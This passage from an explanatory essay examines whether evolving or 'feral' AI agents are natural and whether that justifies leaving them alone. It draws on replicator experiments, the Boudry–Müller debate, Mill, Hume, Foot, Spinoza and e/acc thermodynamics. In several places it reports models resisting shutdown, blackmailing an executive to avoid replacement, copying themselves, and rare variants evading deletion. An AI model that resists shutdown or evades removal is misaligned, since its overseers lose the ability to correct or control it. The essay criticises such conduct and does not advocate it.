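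A later study by the same Google team changed the explanation. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that recognises a replicator before it has spread, and used it to compare the soup with generating programs at random.

| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
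| Random, with the byte frequencies seen in soups before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random, with about half the bytes being instructions | 450,000 |

With a suitable mixture of bytes, replicators arose faster by chance alone than through interaction between programs. But programs that never interact cannot take over a soup, however well they could copy themselves. Selection therefore explains why a replicator spreads, even if the first one arose by chance.

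The experiments show that copying and selection can begin in a computer without anyone writing a replicator. They provide much less evidence about whether AI agents will escape, because the researchers built a world in which any program could overwrite its neighbour, which ordinary computers are designed to prevent. A working program of 64 bytes can also arise by chance, but the billions of numbers in a language model cannot. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) adds that such replicators mainly copy a description of themselves, while the host system builds the copy. An AI agent would more likely become feral by using programming skills that people had trained into it.

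Replicators can also evolve to do useful work. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) began with random 32-byte programs and found that self-copying and the ability to solve mathematical problems evolved together. The tasks also affected how the programs copied themselves. The researchers chose the tasks but let self-copying emerge on its own, so the experiment falls somewhere between selective breeding and natural selection.

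### How close is AI to going feral?

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI development was moving towards uncontrolled evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control selection and reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts the distinction but thinks current AI is still firmly in the breeder scenario.

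One test case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which selects a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. If the criterion is who controls reproduction, this is breeding, even though a language model writes the variations.

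Müller and his co-authors also object that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which didn't affect how easy the animals were to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species. Boudry answers that chess computers far surpass grandmasters and are no harder to control. The comparison is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent may have access to the internet and a bank account. Boudry also holds that a drive for self-preservation must come either from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Yet models have already resisted shutdown in tests without being programmed for self-preservation or going through such selection. He attributes this behaviour to models continuing a familiar story, but a copy that resists deletion for that reason is still harder to delete.

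When developers publish a model's weights, many people can copy and modify it, and Müller and his co-authors think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs for different traits. He has a point, because varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same trait. Durability may be an exception, because copies that are hard to delete will tend to accumulate regardless of what else users want from them.

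Efforts to remove feral agents could make this worse, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose developers still delete 20% of the faster variant's copies each week, but a rare form of it evades most searches and loses only 5%. Its growth factor is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045. Starting from one copy in a million, it would reach half the population in about six years, and the ordinary form would disappear. Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eradicate but expects a lasting arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe.

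In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic faults. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but it could allow evolution to begin outside human control.

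Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that a deployed model gains nothing from deceiving people. A gene has metaphorical "interests" because its effects determine how many copies of it exist later, whereas a model's future copies don't depend on whether its deceptions succeed. This is less clear when developers choose which models to release. If two models share a fault that shows up in testing in only one of them, developers will retrain that one and release the other. Selection can thus favour a hidden fault even if neither model has a motive to hide it. Boudry and Friederich would rightly say that a Darwinian explanation also requires the fault to build up over generations, and nobody has shown that this is happening.

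Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest making the dispute more concrete by checking a system for five things: whether it can create new instances by itself, whether its changes persist in later versions, whether it has a source of variation, whether anything selects among the variants, and whether it has access to outside resources. A system with all five properties could form a lineage even if it were not very intelligent. The OpenLife agents rewrote their own files, depended on a budget and had internet access, but the experiment ran six agents, not a line of descendants.

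### Humans and AI as a single evolutionary individual

Selection might also act on people and AI together. In 2025, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed that the two could become one evolutionary individual, a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. They compare this to the origin of the complex cell, which arose when two ancient microbes merged. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs in people's growing dependence on AI and in its influence on their choice of partners and careers. In one possible future, people would provide energy and reproduction, while AI would be the centre for information.

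Dependence alone would not create such an individual. Rainey explains in a 2026 article that the combination of human and AI would itself have to reproduce and pass on its traits. Today's AI systems can change which people do well, but the combination does not reproduce. It could do so if AI lineages that reproduced by themselves formed stable partnerships with people, or if each child received an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. Companies could also reproduce. If a company stored its routines and knowledge in an AI system, others could copy the system and recruit new staff to work under it, producing descendant companies that resembled the first.

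Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a human–AI combination could evolve as a unit but would need further organisation to think as one.

Hochberg describes such a transition as "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier ones reduced the autonomy of the parts but led to more complex and stable forms of life. Rainey's article is less reassuring. The microbe that became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy, lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Humans could end up in a similar position, and having created the AI would not protect them. Losing control of their own lives would be bad for people even if the whole became more stable.

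### What is natural about natural selection?

Darwin introduced natural selection by comparing it with the work of breeders. He used "natural" in something close to the contrast sense, because in natural selection nobody decides which animals will reproduce. Lewontin's definition covers breeding as well as selection in the wild. AI development is therefore natural selection in Lewontin's sense, but that makes it natural only in the inclusive sense. It is mostly not natural selection in Darwin's narrower sense, because people choose which systems to copy.

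Feral agents that competed without supervision would come much closer to what Darwin meant by natural selection. If AI systems deliberately designed their successors, their evolution could count as natural in the contrast sense, because no human would be choosing. But Boudry and Friederich rightly point out that such selection would not be blind.

Under any of these meanings, selection explains which variants spread, without judging how good they are. The agent that reaches 54% of the population after 50 weeks could be a tutoring program or a spam program. "Fitness" here means reproductive success, as it does in Fisher's theorem, which relates the rate at which selection raises average fitness to the genetic variation in fitness.

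Rainey's article describes the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, a lineage that is natural in every relevant sense. The tumours began as one animal's cells, escaped the body's controls and now pass from devil to devil, accumulating mutations under natural selection. Their success shows that they are good at spreading, but it doesn't show that they are worth more than the devils.

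## Can a fact about nature show what ought to be done?

Nobody thinks that vets should leave the Tasmanian devils' tumours alone because the tumours are natural. Yet people sometimes reason in this way about AI:

1. Advanced AI agents are natural.
2. People should therefore let them develop and act without interference.

This argument is an **appeal to nature**, which infers "this is good" or "this should be allowed" from "this is natural". It draws a norm from a classification, so it needs another premise, such as "People should not interfere with anything natural". It is then valid if "natural" has the same meaning throughout.

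The missing premise, that people should always leave natural things alone, is hard to believe. Smallpox was natural, and few people regret that health workers eradicated it. A more cautious premise would be that people should leave natural things alone unless they have a good reason not to. That would create only a presumption in favour of AI agents, which evidence of danger could outweigh. The argument would also still need a single meaning of "natural" under which AI agents are natural and the cautious premise is true.

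### Mill's dilemma

Mill tested the advice to follow nature against his two main senses of the word. He concluded that the advice is empty in the inclusive sense, and both irrational and immoral in the contrast sense.

In the inclusive sense of "nature", everyone follows nature whatever they do. A person who swallows poison obeys the same laws as a person who eats a meal. Likewise, a company that releases an AI agent and a government that shuts it down are both following nature. Telling people to follow nature therefore gives them no guidance, and neither does telling them not to interfere with it, since their interference is natural too. AI is natural in this sense, but that is no reason to let it proceed rather than stop it.

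Mill suspected that many people confuse the empty advice to follow nature with the sensible advice to study it. Someone crossing a narrow bridge with no parapet obeys the law of gravitation even if they fall, but thinking about balance can help them stay on. Similarly, developers can study what makes agents resist shutdown and use what they learn when designing them. But this advice is only about how to achieve one's aims, so it would help a saboteur as much as a safety engineer.

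In the contrast sense, a rule to follow nature would mean giving up deliberate action. Mill points out that digging, ploughing, building and wearing clothes would all break it. Anyone who admires a bridge or a lightning rod already accepts that people may improve on what happens without human action. The rule is even less help to a defender of AI, because it would have forbidden building AI agents.

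Behaviour that nobody intended, such as an agent's unplanned copying of itself, can be natural under the narrower wording of the contrast sense, but that isn't enough reason to leave it alone. Mill's charge of immorality applies to the argument that it is. He wrote that "nearly all the things which men are hanged or imprisoned for" happen in nature every day. Storms and diseases kill people, often after long suffering, and a small chemical change in an edible root can starve a million. If people had to allow whatever happens spontaneously, they would have to allow all of this. An agent's unplanned habit could be harmless or disastrous, and we can't tell which from the fact that nobody planned it.

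Mill rejects the optimist's reply that natural evils serve good purposes in the long run, a reply that could also be made about any harm that AI causes. He argues that nobody consistently believes it, since anyone who did would think it wrong to drain an unhealthy marsh, cure a toothache or put up an umbrella. He grants that good sometimes comes out of evil, but points out that it comes out of crimes too. If the Great Fire of London made the city healthier, it would have done so even if arsonists had started it.

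A better defence of leaving nature alone appeals to experience. Bodies and ecosystems have lasted a long time, and people who interfere with them often cause unforeseen harm. Mill accepts a similar argument about instincts, most of which must be useful or the species would have died out. But this defence depends on a long record, and AI agents have existed for only a few years. The same reasoning therefore supports caution about letting them change institutions that people have relied on for generations.

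### Hume on "ought" and Moore on "good"

David Hume had raised a more general difficulty in 1740. He noticed that writers on morality would begin with statements about what is the case and then suddenly switch to statements about what ought to be the case, as the appeal to nature does. He thought they owed their readers an explanation, because "ought" expresses something new, and it is hard to see how it could follow from statements of an entirely different sort.

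Hume's remark still allows facts to be relevant to ethics. If an agent is about to delete a hospital's records, and people ought to protect patients, then its operators ought to stop it. The fact about the agent matters because people already accept the norm about patients. "The agent is natural" could matter in the same way, but only if someone gave people a reason to accept a norm about natural things.

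Philosophers have looked for valid arguments that move from facts to an "ought" without such a norm. In 1960 Arthur Prior noted that "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is valid, but because the first half of the conclusion is already known to be true, the conclusion gives no guidance on how to treat New Zealanders. John Searle made a more serious attempt in 1964. He argued that if Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars" in ordinary circumstances, then Jones ought to pay. Critics replied that this follows only for people who accept the rules of promising. Even if Searle was right, his example depends on an institution in which saying certain words creates an obligation, and evolution is not such an institution.

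One of Hume's examples resembles the debate over AI succession. An oak drops a seed, and the sapling grows taller than the parent tree and kills it. The sapling has the same relation to the oak as a child who murders a parent has to that parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume concluded that people don't discover wrongness just by examining how things are related. A successionist such as the computer scientist Richard Sutton or the writer Daniel Faggella might compare an AI that displaced humanity to the sapling, while a critic might compare it to the murderer. Both comparisons fit the fact that people made the AI and it replaced them.

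In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that "good" doesn't mean "natural", or "pleasant", or anything else of that sort. If "good" meant "natural", anyone who understood both words would know that natural things are good, just as anyone who understands "bachelor" knows that bachelors are unmarried. But people can understand both words and still wonder whether some natural thing is good. Moore used similar **open questions** to reject the other definitions. He criticised the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer for writing as if "more evolved" meant "better".

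This argument concerns only the meanings of words, so goodness could still turn out to be some natural property. Water is H₂O, even though the two terms differ in meaning and a person who knows no chemistry can wonder whether it is. A supporter of the manifesto of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which urges people to follow tendencies it finds in physics, could use this reply against Moore. But the reply only shows that such an identity is possible. Chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, because they could split it into hydrogen and oxygen and recombine them. Someone who held that goodness is naturalness would first have to explain how smallpox was good, since it was natural.

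### Can a machine be a good specimen of its kind?

Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson offered a more promising way to get from facts to standards. They argued that some ordinary descriptions of living things already contain standards. Their argument uses "nature" in the characteristic sense, which Mill's dilemma does not cover.

Thompson discusses sentences such as "The mayfly breeds shortly before dying". This sentence is true even though most mayflies die before they can breed, because it describes how a mayfly's life goes when nothing goes wrong. It therefore gives a standard that individual mayflies can fail to meet. Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), adds that a feature sets such a standard only if it plays a part in how members of the kind live and reproduce. Wolves get their food by hunting in packs, so a wolf that eats its share but never joins the hunt is defective as a wolf. Foot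 evaluates people in the same way. People can't live well unless they can rely on one another, so a person who breaks promises whenever it is convenient has a defect too.

For a self-preserving machine, the reasoning would go like this:

1. Agents of kind K keep spare copies running, and this is how they stay in operation.
2. This agent belongs to kind K but keeps no spare copies.
3. This agent is defective as a K.

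The large differences between current models don't by themselves refute the first line, because most mayflies don't breed either. But Foot and Thompson were writing about living things, and agents may not have a way of life for such a sentence to describe. The standards for an artefact come from its makers, so on Baker's account of malfunction, an agent built to accept shutdown is malfunctioning if it copies itself to avoid shutdown. In a member of kind K, the same behaviour would be a strength. Current agents are much closer to artefacts, since people power, repair and retrain them. The asteroid robots that Boyd imagined in The New Atlantis would have a better claim to standards of their own, since they would build their own successors.

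Suppose some machines did have such standards, and a good specimen was one that skilfully resisted being switched off. Other beings would still have no reason to yield to it. A good wolf catches deer and a good deer escapes from wolves, but neither has to give way because the other is a good specimen. Doctors try to kill malaria parasites, including good specimens that hide well from the immune system. For Foot, what people have reason to do depends on what human beings need, including care for children and trust between strangers. Her theory would therefore give people reasons to defend these things against a machine that threatened them, however good a specimen it was.

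People might still have reasons to be kind to machines. If a machine could suffer, a good person would take that into account, just as a good person doesn't torment dogs. This wouldn't depend on how good a specimen the machine was, since an injured dog is a worse specimen than a healthy one but has a stronger claim to help.

Developers also can't use Foot's approach to decide what goals to give an AI system. A botanist can find out what an oak needs because oaks already exist and have a way of life. Developers have to choose what kind of agent to build, and they can't use the standards of a kind to decide whether to create it. Mill noticed the same problem with education. He thought the only human nature worth following was that of the best people, which education had improved, but that even this nature could not be the basic standard of conduct, because whoever chose the education rationally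 must already have had a standard. Developers' reasoning would be circular in the same way if they trained a model to be obedient and then cited its obedient nature as proof that obedience was the right goal.

Some people make the more modest claim that every natural inclination deserves some outlet, which would mean that a self-preserving agent should have at least some freedom to protect itself. Mill considered this claim about human instincts and replied that some, such as a love of dominating others, should wither from disuse. Whether an inclination deserves an outlet depends on what it leads to. Self-preservation is useful to the people an agent works for when it keeps the agent from crashing its own server, but not when it leads the agent to blackmail an executive to avoid replacement.

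### Spinoza on the striving to persist

Anyone who thinks that self-preservation deserves respect may hope for support from Baruch Spinoza, who made it the essence of everything. Part III of Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677) argues that each thing, considered in itself, "endeavours to persist in its own being". The Latin word for this striving is **conatus**. The argument has four main steps:

- Only an external cause can destroy a thing, because the definition of a thing says what it is and contains nothing that would abolish it (proposition 4).
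- Things that could destroy one another cannot exist together in the same thing (proposition 5).
- Each thing expresses, in a limited way, the power of God, which Spinoza identifies with nature. It contains nothing that could end its existence and is opposed to everything that could, so it strives to go on existing (proposition 6).
- This striving is the actual essence of the thing (proposition 7).

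The philosopher Viljanen credits Jonathan Bennett with finding the most serious problem in the usual reading of this proof. Even if nothing can destroy itself, it doesn't follow that anything exerts itself against destruction, since a stone might do neither. A program that deletes itself after finishing its task seems to be a counterexample even to the premise that nothing can destroy itself. Spinoza could answer that the deletion really comes from outside, because a programmer arranged it. But by the same reasoning, if training produced an agent's habit of copying itself, that habit also comes from outside and is no evidence of the agent's own striving.

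If the proof works, it applies to thermostats and people as well as to AI agents, so it can't show that an AI agent's striving deserves more respect than theirs. In the preface to Part IV, Spinoza says that a thing is not more perfect for having existed longer. He also denies that "good" and "bad" describe things in themselves. Music is good for someone melancholy, bad for someone in mourning, and neither for someone deaf. In Part III, he says that people call a thing good because they strive for it, rather than the other way around. An agent's continued operation could therefore be good for the agent and bad for the people around it.

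Spinoza's remarks on animals show that he thought one being's striving places few obligations on others. In a note to proposition 37 of Part IV, he accepts that animals have feelings but says that people may use them as they please, because their nature is different from ours. He adds that people and animals have the same rights against each other, but then says that people in fact have far more, because a being's right depends on its power.

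On these principles, people are at least as justified in resisting an AI agent as the agent is in preserving itself. Both strive to persist, and the agent's nature presumably differs from a human being's at least as much as an animal's does. The appendix to Part IV also says that people may remove whatever they judge harmful to them, in whatever way seems safest, so they need not wait until the agent has done something wrong.

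The equality might not last, because if right depends on power, an AI system more powerful than humanity would have more right over people than they had over it. But for Spinoza a natural right is a freedom to act, which doesn't oblige anyone else to cooperate. In another book, he says that big fish eat little fish by natural right, and the little fish are just as free to swim away. In his view, justice and injustice exist only where people have set up common laws. So it would not be wrong for people to resist a stronger machine, even if they had no hope of succeeding.

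Spinoza offers a reason for cooperation. He holds that people who live by reason agree in nature, and that nothing is more useful to a person than another such person. He was writing about humans, but one could extend his argument to a machine that lived by reason in his demanding sense. People would then have grounds to cooperate with it, though not to give up their own judgement, and they would first need evidence that it did live by reason in that sense.

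Many readers will reject Spinoza's view of animals because they think suffering matters whatever the nature of the being that suffers. Powerful machines give them another reason to reject it. If a difference in nature allowed people to treat animals as they liked, it would also allow such a machine to treat people as it liked.

### From "artificial" to "bad"

Some opponents of AI argue in the opposite direction, that AI is dangerous or wrong because it is artificial. This argument also relies on an unstated premise, that artificial things are bad, and Mill's examples of clothes and bridges contradict it.

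*Actually, natural is neutral* (Scott and Rozin, 2020) gives evidence that natural things are not reliably safer either. Plants produce pesticides against insects and fungi. By weight, these make up 99.99% of the pesticides people eat, and they are about as carcinogenic as commercial ones. Ephedra, a shrub used in herbal weight-loss remedies, was linked to dozens of deaths before the United States banned it. Natural and herbal supplements still send about 23,000 Americans to emergency rooms each year. Scott and Rozin conclude that people should judge each product by its own risks and benefits.

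Being artificial can still be indirect evidence of risk, since new technologies have no long record of safe use. Scott and Rozin give little weight to fears of unforeseen effects, which they say could have blocked antibiotics, water filtration and computers. Such fears deserve more weight for AI agents, because an antibiotic can't resist being withdrawn, whereas some models have resisted shutdown in tests. But this worry is about what the agents can do, and people would have it about a wild organism with the same abilities.

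### Why naturalness persuades people

Psychologists have studied the preference for natural things mainly with food, water and medicine, and have found that people judge how natural something is largely by what others have done to it. At Philadelphia's main railway station, the psychologist Paul Rozin asked 97 people about spring water and 99 about tomato paste. The questionnaires described products after someone had removed an ingredient and put it back, or added one and taken it out again. The final product was identical to the original, but on a scale from 0 to 100, people rated it about 30 points less natural for water and about 20 points less natural for tomato paste. They also found it less acceptable, by 5 to 8 points for water and 14 to 16 for tomato paste.

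Some kinds of intervention reduce perceived naturalness more than others. In *The Meaning of "Natural"* (2005), Rozin asked American students and members of the Philadelphia jury pool to rate how natural things were before and after changes such as freezing, domestication and genetic engineering. They rated a cocker spaniel only a little less natural than a wolf, although breeding has changed dogs enormously. Inserting a single gene lowered the ratings much more.

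People also expect natural things to be better. *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature* reports that American adults consider natural products safer, more effective and more appealing to the senses, sometimes even when they are inferior. Many still prefer the natural product when researchers stipulate that it and the alternative are chemically identical or have identical effects, so practical benefits don't fully explain this. The preference starts early. The University of Edinburgh describes research with 374 American adults and children, in which researchers showed 137 children aged six to ten three apples and said that one came from a farm, one came from a tree inside a laboratory, and one was made by people in a laboratory. Like adults, children rated food they thought natural as tastier, safer and more desirable.

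The preference extends to injuries and to moral judgements. According to *Challenging the Biomimetic Promise* (2025), there is some evidence that people would rather be injured by lightning than suffer the same injury from a fallen power line. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* cites an experiment by Scheske and Schnall in which students were more likely to call taking a drug to improve one's thinking morally wrong if the drug was artificial than if it was herbal.

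For some people, opposition to unnatural things is close to an absolute rule. *The Nature of Natural* (Scott, 2017) reports a survey Scott conducted with Yoel Inbar and Rozin, which asked American adults about genetically engineered plants and animals. Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 64% were opposed, and 71% of these opponents wanted a ban however great the benefits and however small the risks. When these absolute opponents imagined someone eating genetically modified food, their disgust averaged 5.48 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.42 for other opponents and 2.62 for supporters. Scott and Rozin later allowed that some respondents may not have meant their answers literally. In other contexts, people weigh costs and benefits. Scott found that they prefer natural treatments more strongly for preventing illness than for curing it, which she explains by a belief that natural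 treatments are safer but weaker.

None of these experiments was about AI, but if people judge naturalness by the amount of human intervention, most will consider an AI agent one of the least natural things there are. A writer can tell them that the agent is as natural as a beaver and defend the claim in the inclusive sense. But their approval of natural things is mostly tied to the contrast sense, and they may extend it to the agent without noticing that the meaning of "natural" has changed.

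The experiments explain why the appeal to nature is persuasive, but they don't show that everyone who prefers natural things is making a mistake. Many people would rather own an original painting than a perfect copy because they care about where a thing came from, and someone can care about a wild forest for the same reason. But valuing things because nobody designed them doesn't give a person a reason to value an AI agent.

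## Does physics give the universe a direction that people should follow?

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement whose supporters want technology, especially AI, to develop as fast as possible. Its best-known figure, Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes revealed his name. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among several technology figures interested in the movement. E/acc supporters also appeal to nature, but they base their appeal on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy.

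The movement set out its reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published on Jezos's blog. The argument has three steps:

1. **Physical:** matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. Life, evolution and intelligence all result from this tendency.
2. **Predictive:** the universe therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations, and intelligence will have to move to non-biological materials to spread to the stars.
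3. **Normative:** people should follow "the will of the universe", speed the process up, and let markets find uses for new technologies instead of restraining them.

Each step needs its own support. For the first, the notes cite the physicist Jeremy England.

### The minimum cost of making a copy

One bacterium often becomes two, but two bacteria never merge back into one bacterium and the food it ate. *Statistical physics of self-replication* (England, 2013) connects this irreversibility to entropy, roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of matter fit what we can observe. Physicists already knew that the more heat a process releases, the less likely its exact reverse is. For example, friction slows a billiard ball and warms the cloth, and the shot could run backwards only if the cloth's atoms returned that heat at exactly the right moments.

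England extended this relation to whole populations of self-replicators. In a short time *dt*, a replicator copies itself with probability *g dt*, and a new copy reverts with probability *δ dt*. The ratio of the two measures how irreversible copying is, and it sets a minimum on the entropy produced:

Δ*s*ₜₒₜ ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*)

- Δ*s*ₜₒₜ is the total entropy produced in making one copy. It is the change in entropy inside the system plus the heat released divided by the temperature, in units that set Boltzmann's constant to 1.
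- *g* is the growth rate, the rate at which each replicator makes copies.
- *δ* is the decay rate, the rate at which a copy turns back into the ingredients it came from.

England applied the bound to an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and takes about four years to break down. The ratio of those times is about 35,000, and its natural logarithm is about 10.5. He estimated that copying must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the real reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts around 30 million years, which would raise the minimum to 16, so a reaction that releases only 10 could not copy DNA at the same speed.

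The bound limits the ratio of the two rates, but how fast a population grows depends on their difference. Three imaginary replicators show how much the ratio and the difference can diverge.

| Copies per hour (*g*) | Decays per hour (*δ*) | Minimum entropy per copy | Net growth per hour (*g* − *δ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.9999 |

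The second replicator grows ten times as fast as the first but has the same minimum entropy production. The third has twice the first's minimum and grows hardly any faster, because the extra entropy production is needed for durability.

England estimated how unlikely it is that all 1.6 billion peptide bonds (the links in proteins) in an *E. coli* cell would break during a 20-minute division cycle, given that a single bond lasts about 600 years. From this he calculated a minimum of about 42 units of entropy per bond. The bacterium releases heat worth about 220 units per bond, less than six times the minimum. England found it remarkable that the cell wastes so little heat. He added that this bound might allow the cell to grow dramatically faster while releasing the same amount.

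None of this means that living things maximise dissipation, the loss of usable energy as heat. Every flight needs a minimum amount of fuel, but airlines don't try to burn as much as they can. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives England's relation and treats the physics behind it as serious, but concludes only that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. Whether it does depends on its chemistry. *A Trade-off between Force and Flow May Lead to Reduced Entropy Production* even suggests that microbes may produce entropy more slowly when they grow faster.

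Kolchinsky (2024) also disputes the bound itself in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*. He points out that England's *δ* covers only reversion to the original ingredients, whereas real replicators usually break down into waste. England assumed that reversion is slower than ordinary breakdown and used breakdown rates in his estimates. But under some conditions, chemists have seen the true reverse of RNA copying take as little as a minute per link, compared with years for ordinary breakdown.

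About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* die per generation, and at that rate the bound requires only 7.6 units of entropy per division. A cell dissipates more than that by splitting a single molecule of ATP, its fuel. A real division produces about 330 billion units, so the inequality holds, but we can learn almost nothing about bacteria from it.

Kolchinsky also argues that no replicator could have both of the constant rates that the bound assumes. If a molecule readily broke down into its ingredients without help, the laws of thermodynamics would require it to form readily from them without help too, so copying would no longer be the main way it was made. This is a strong objection to treating the bound as a general law of growth and death, but it doesn't affect the underlying relation between heat and irreversibility.

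### Does matter adapt to dissipate more?

The notes rely mainly on a later idea of England's, **dissipative adaptation**, which he and his co-authors developed in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014). *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (Marsh, 2022) explains that a structure often needs a burst of energy to get over a barrier into a new shape. If the structure then loses that energy as heat, it can't use the energy to go back. So changes that happen while a structure is absorbing energy well tend to last, and after many such changes the structure can look adapted to its energy source.

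Marsh calls the idea "still somewhat controversial". A path that absorbs a lot of energy is more likely than its reverse, but it need not be more likely than a different path from the same starting point. In a simulated chemical system that England studied with Kachman and Owen, absorbing more energy produced lasting changes, but the final states absorbed energy less well than the earlier ones. England had warned of this in 2015, writing that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet", as quoted in a comment on the forum post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*.

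The post finds no mistake in England's derivation but shows that it predicts little by itself. Dissipation is one of four terms in the equation that compares two possible outcomes. The others are how close each outcome is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the system could go back from it, and how much dissipation varies between the paths that lead to it.

A simplified calculation shows why the other terms matter. Suppose outcomes A and B have the same energy, and every path to A dissipates 10 units more than every path to B. That alone would make A *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely than B. But if the reverse transition from A is a million times less likely than the one from B, because A is much harder to reach or leave, B is still about 45 times more likely than A. The notes are right that dissipation has an exponential effect, but it makes high-dissipation futures more likely only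 if everything else is equal.

### From molecules to civilisations

The second step applies this physics to the future of the whole universe. England's theory covers systems that exchange heat with their surroundings while an outside source drives them, as sunlight drives the Earth. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* objects that the theory doesn't apply to the universe as a whole because, as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe drives it.

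Even where the theory does apply, dissipation is a poor guide to where life will appear. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly as much sunlight in total, yet it has no life. Black holes are a worse problem for the forecast, because they hold vastly more entropy than stars and planets. By the post's calculation, throwing nutrients into a black hole formed from a star would produce far more entropy than feeding them to bacteria. If the universe favoured whatever produced the most entropy, it would favour black holes over civilisations.

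Even among living things, those that dissipate more do not always work better. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, give three counterexamples from models of biological processes. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells, is most efficient at an intermediate concentration of its fuel. Beyond that, adding fuel increases dissipation but lowers efficiency. A model of a daily biological clock keeps time most regularly at an intermediate rate of dissipation, and a model of how cells adjust to a stimulus shows no general link between dissipation and accuracy. These models cover only small parts of organisms, so they don't show how evolution as a whole proceeds.

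As part of the forecast, the notes also say that civilisations turn free energy into "utility", and that unconscious forms of higher intelligence would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage to conscious ones. England's equations describe heat, entropy and probability, and have no term for utility, intelligence or consciousness. A data centre that draws a megawatt gives off about a megawatt of heat whether its computers are designing medicines or generating random numbers.

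### The doctor who follows the universe

Suppose, however, that the universe did favour energy-hungry civilisations run by machines. A reader who replied to the notes tested the third step with a story. Your mother has cancer, and her doctor could treat it. He declines because, he says, the will of the universe is that she should die and her body should nourish younger living things. He says little about cancer and spends the visit explaining how soil recycles nitrogen.

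The doctor may be right about the nitrogen, but he mistakenly treats a fact about what happens as a reason to let it happen. This ignores the gap between "is" and "ought" that Hume described.

A defender of e/acc could answer that the doctor has misread the universe's direction, since a living person does more for civilisation than a dead one. But if the treatment would use more resources than the patient could ever give back, the doctor should let her die by the standard of energy capture. Most people would still want him to treat her, because her life matters to her and to her family. The e/acc standard therefore gives the wrong answer even when the doctor applies it correctly.

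Another defence is that e/acc supporters want people to help life and intelligence expand, not to accept whatever happens. People can value that expansion, but they would then be following their own value and not the will of the universe. They would have to show why it should outweigh other values, such as protecting the lives of people who exist now. Someone who shared the value might also want to slow AI development if rushing risked a catastrophe that ended the expansion.

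Predicting that physics will lead to the e/acc future doesn't show that people should pursue it. As *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* remarks, someone who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If physics made the e/acc future inevitable, nobody would need to urge people towards it. If people can speed it up or slow it down, they obey the laws of nature either way, so, as Mill argued, obeying those laws is no reason to choose one over the other.

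### Competition and control

The best argument in the notes is about how societies learn. Officials see only part of what happens, information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top spreads downwards. Rules meant to steer the economy are based on models much simpler than the economy itself. Many competing companies, by contrast, can try different things and drop what fails. The notes conclude that societies should preserve variety and let markets adapt.

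They derive the value of variety from a theorem that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their version, the average fitness of any population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, or how widely its members differ in reproductive success. Fisher's theorem is narrower. It equates the rise in average fitness that natural selection causes with the **additive genetic variance** in fitness, the part that comes from adding up the separate effects of genes. Parents pass this part on reliably, unlike luck or the effects of particular combinations of genes.

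The sickle-cell gene shows why the difference matters. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the gene are often better off than people with none, because one copy protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. Once the gene's frequency is stable, people still differ greatly in fitness for genetic reasons, but the additive variance is zero and selection no longer raises average fitness.

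Even where all the variance counts, the theorem describes how fast average fitness rises, not how high it is. For example, two variants of an AI agent might copy themselves exactly, with one multiplying by 1.1 each week and the other staying constant in number. When each makes up half the population, average fitness is 1.05 and the variance is 0.0025. Over the next week, average fitness rises by the variance divided by the average, or about 0.0024. It reaches its maximum of 1.1 only when the faster variant has taken over completely. By then the variance is zero, so selection has removed the variety that, according to the notes, should be preserved.

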